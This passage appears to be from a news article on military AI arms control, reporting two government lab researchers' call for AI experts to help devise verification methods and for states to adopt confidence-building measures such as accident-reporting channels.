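Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing verification methods and in defining the risks precisely enough for diplomats to negotiate about them. Researchers can't make a government admit inspectors, and many who know the most advanced models work for companies that sell them to armed forces. Their help would still be valuable, because diplomats are unlikely to devise a reliable test for a neural network themselves.

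The two researchers concede that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. For example, states could tell each other how they retest systems after updates, or agree on a channel for reporting accidents. Hugging Face went five days without knowing who had attacked it. A government in that position would need to hear from the other side much sooner and have some reason to believe what it heard.
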